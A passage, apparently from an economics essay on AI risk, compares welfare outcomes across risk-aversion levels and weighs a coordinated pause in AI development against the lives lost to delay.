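|---|---|---|
| 0 | +39% | +38% |
| 1 | +0.7% | +13% |
| 2 | −43% | −18% |

A person with a gamma of 0 would narrowly reject the test, while anyone with a gamma of 1 or more would strongly favor it. With a gamma of 2, even the tested technology is worse than no technology, so that person should wait for a better test.

Delay can also lead to more deaths. If AI would halve mortality, as in Jones's hopeful case, each year's delay means that an extra 0.5% of people die. When we count only people alive today and weigh each death equally, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. A pause by one company while its rivals carry on would have trouble lowering the risk that much, but a pause that all the leading developers joined and used to improve their tests could easily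 do so if the risk is anywhere near 10%.
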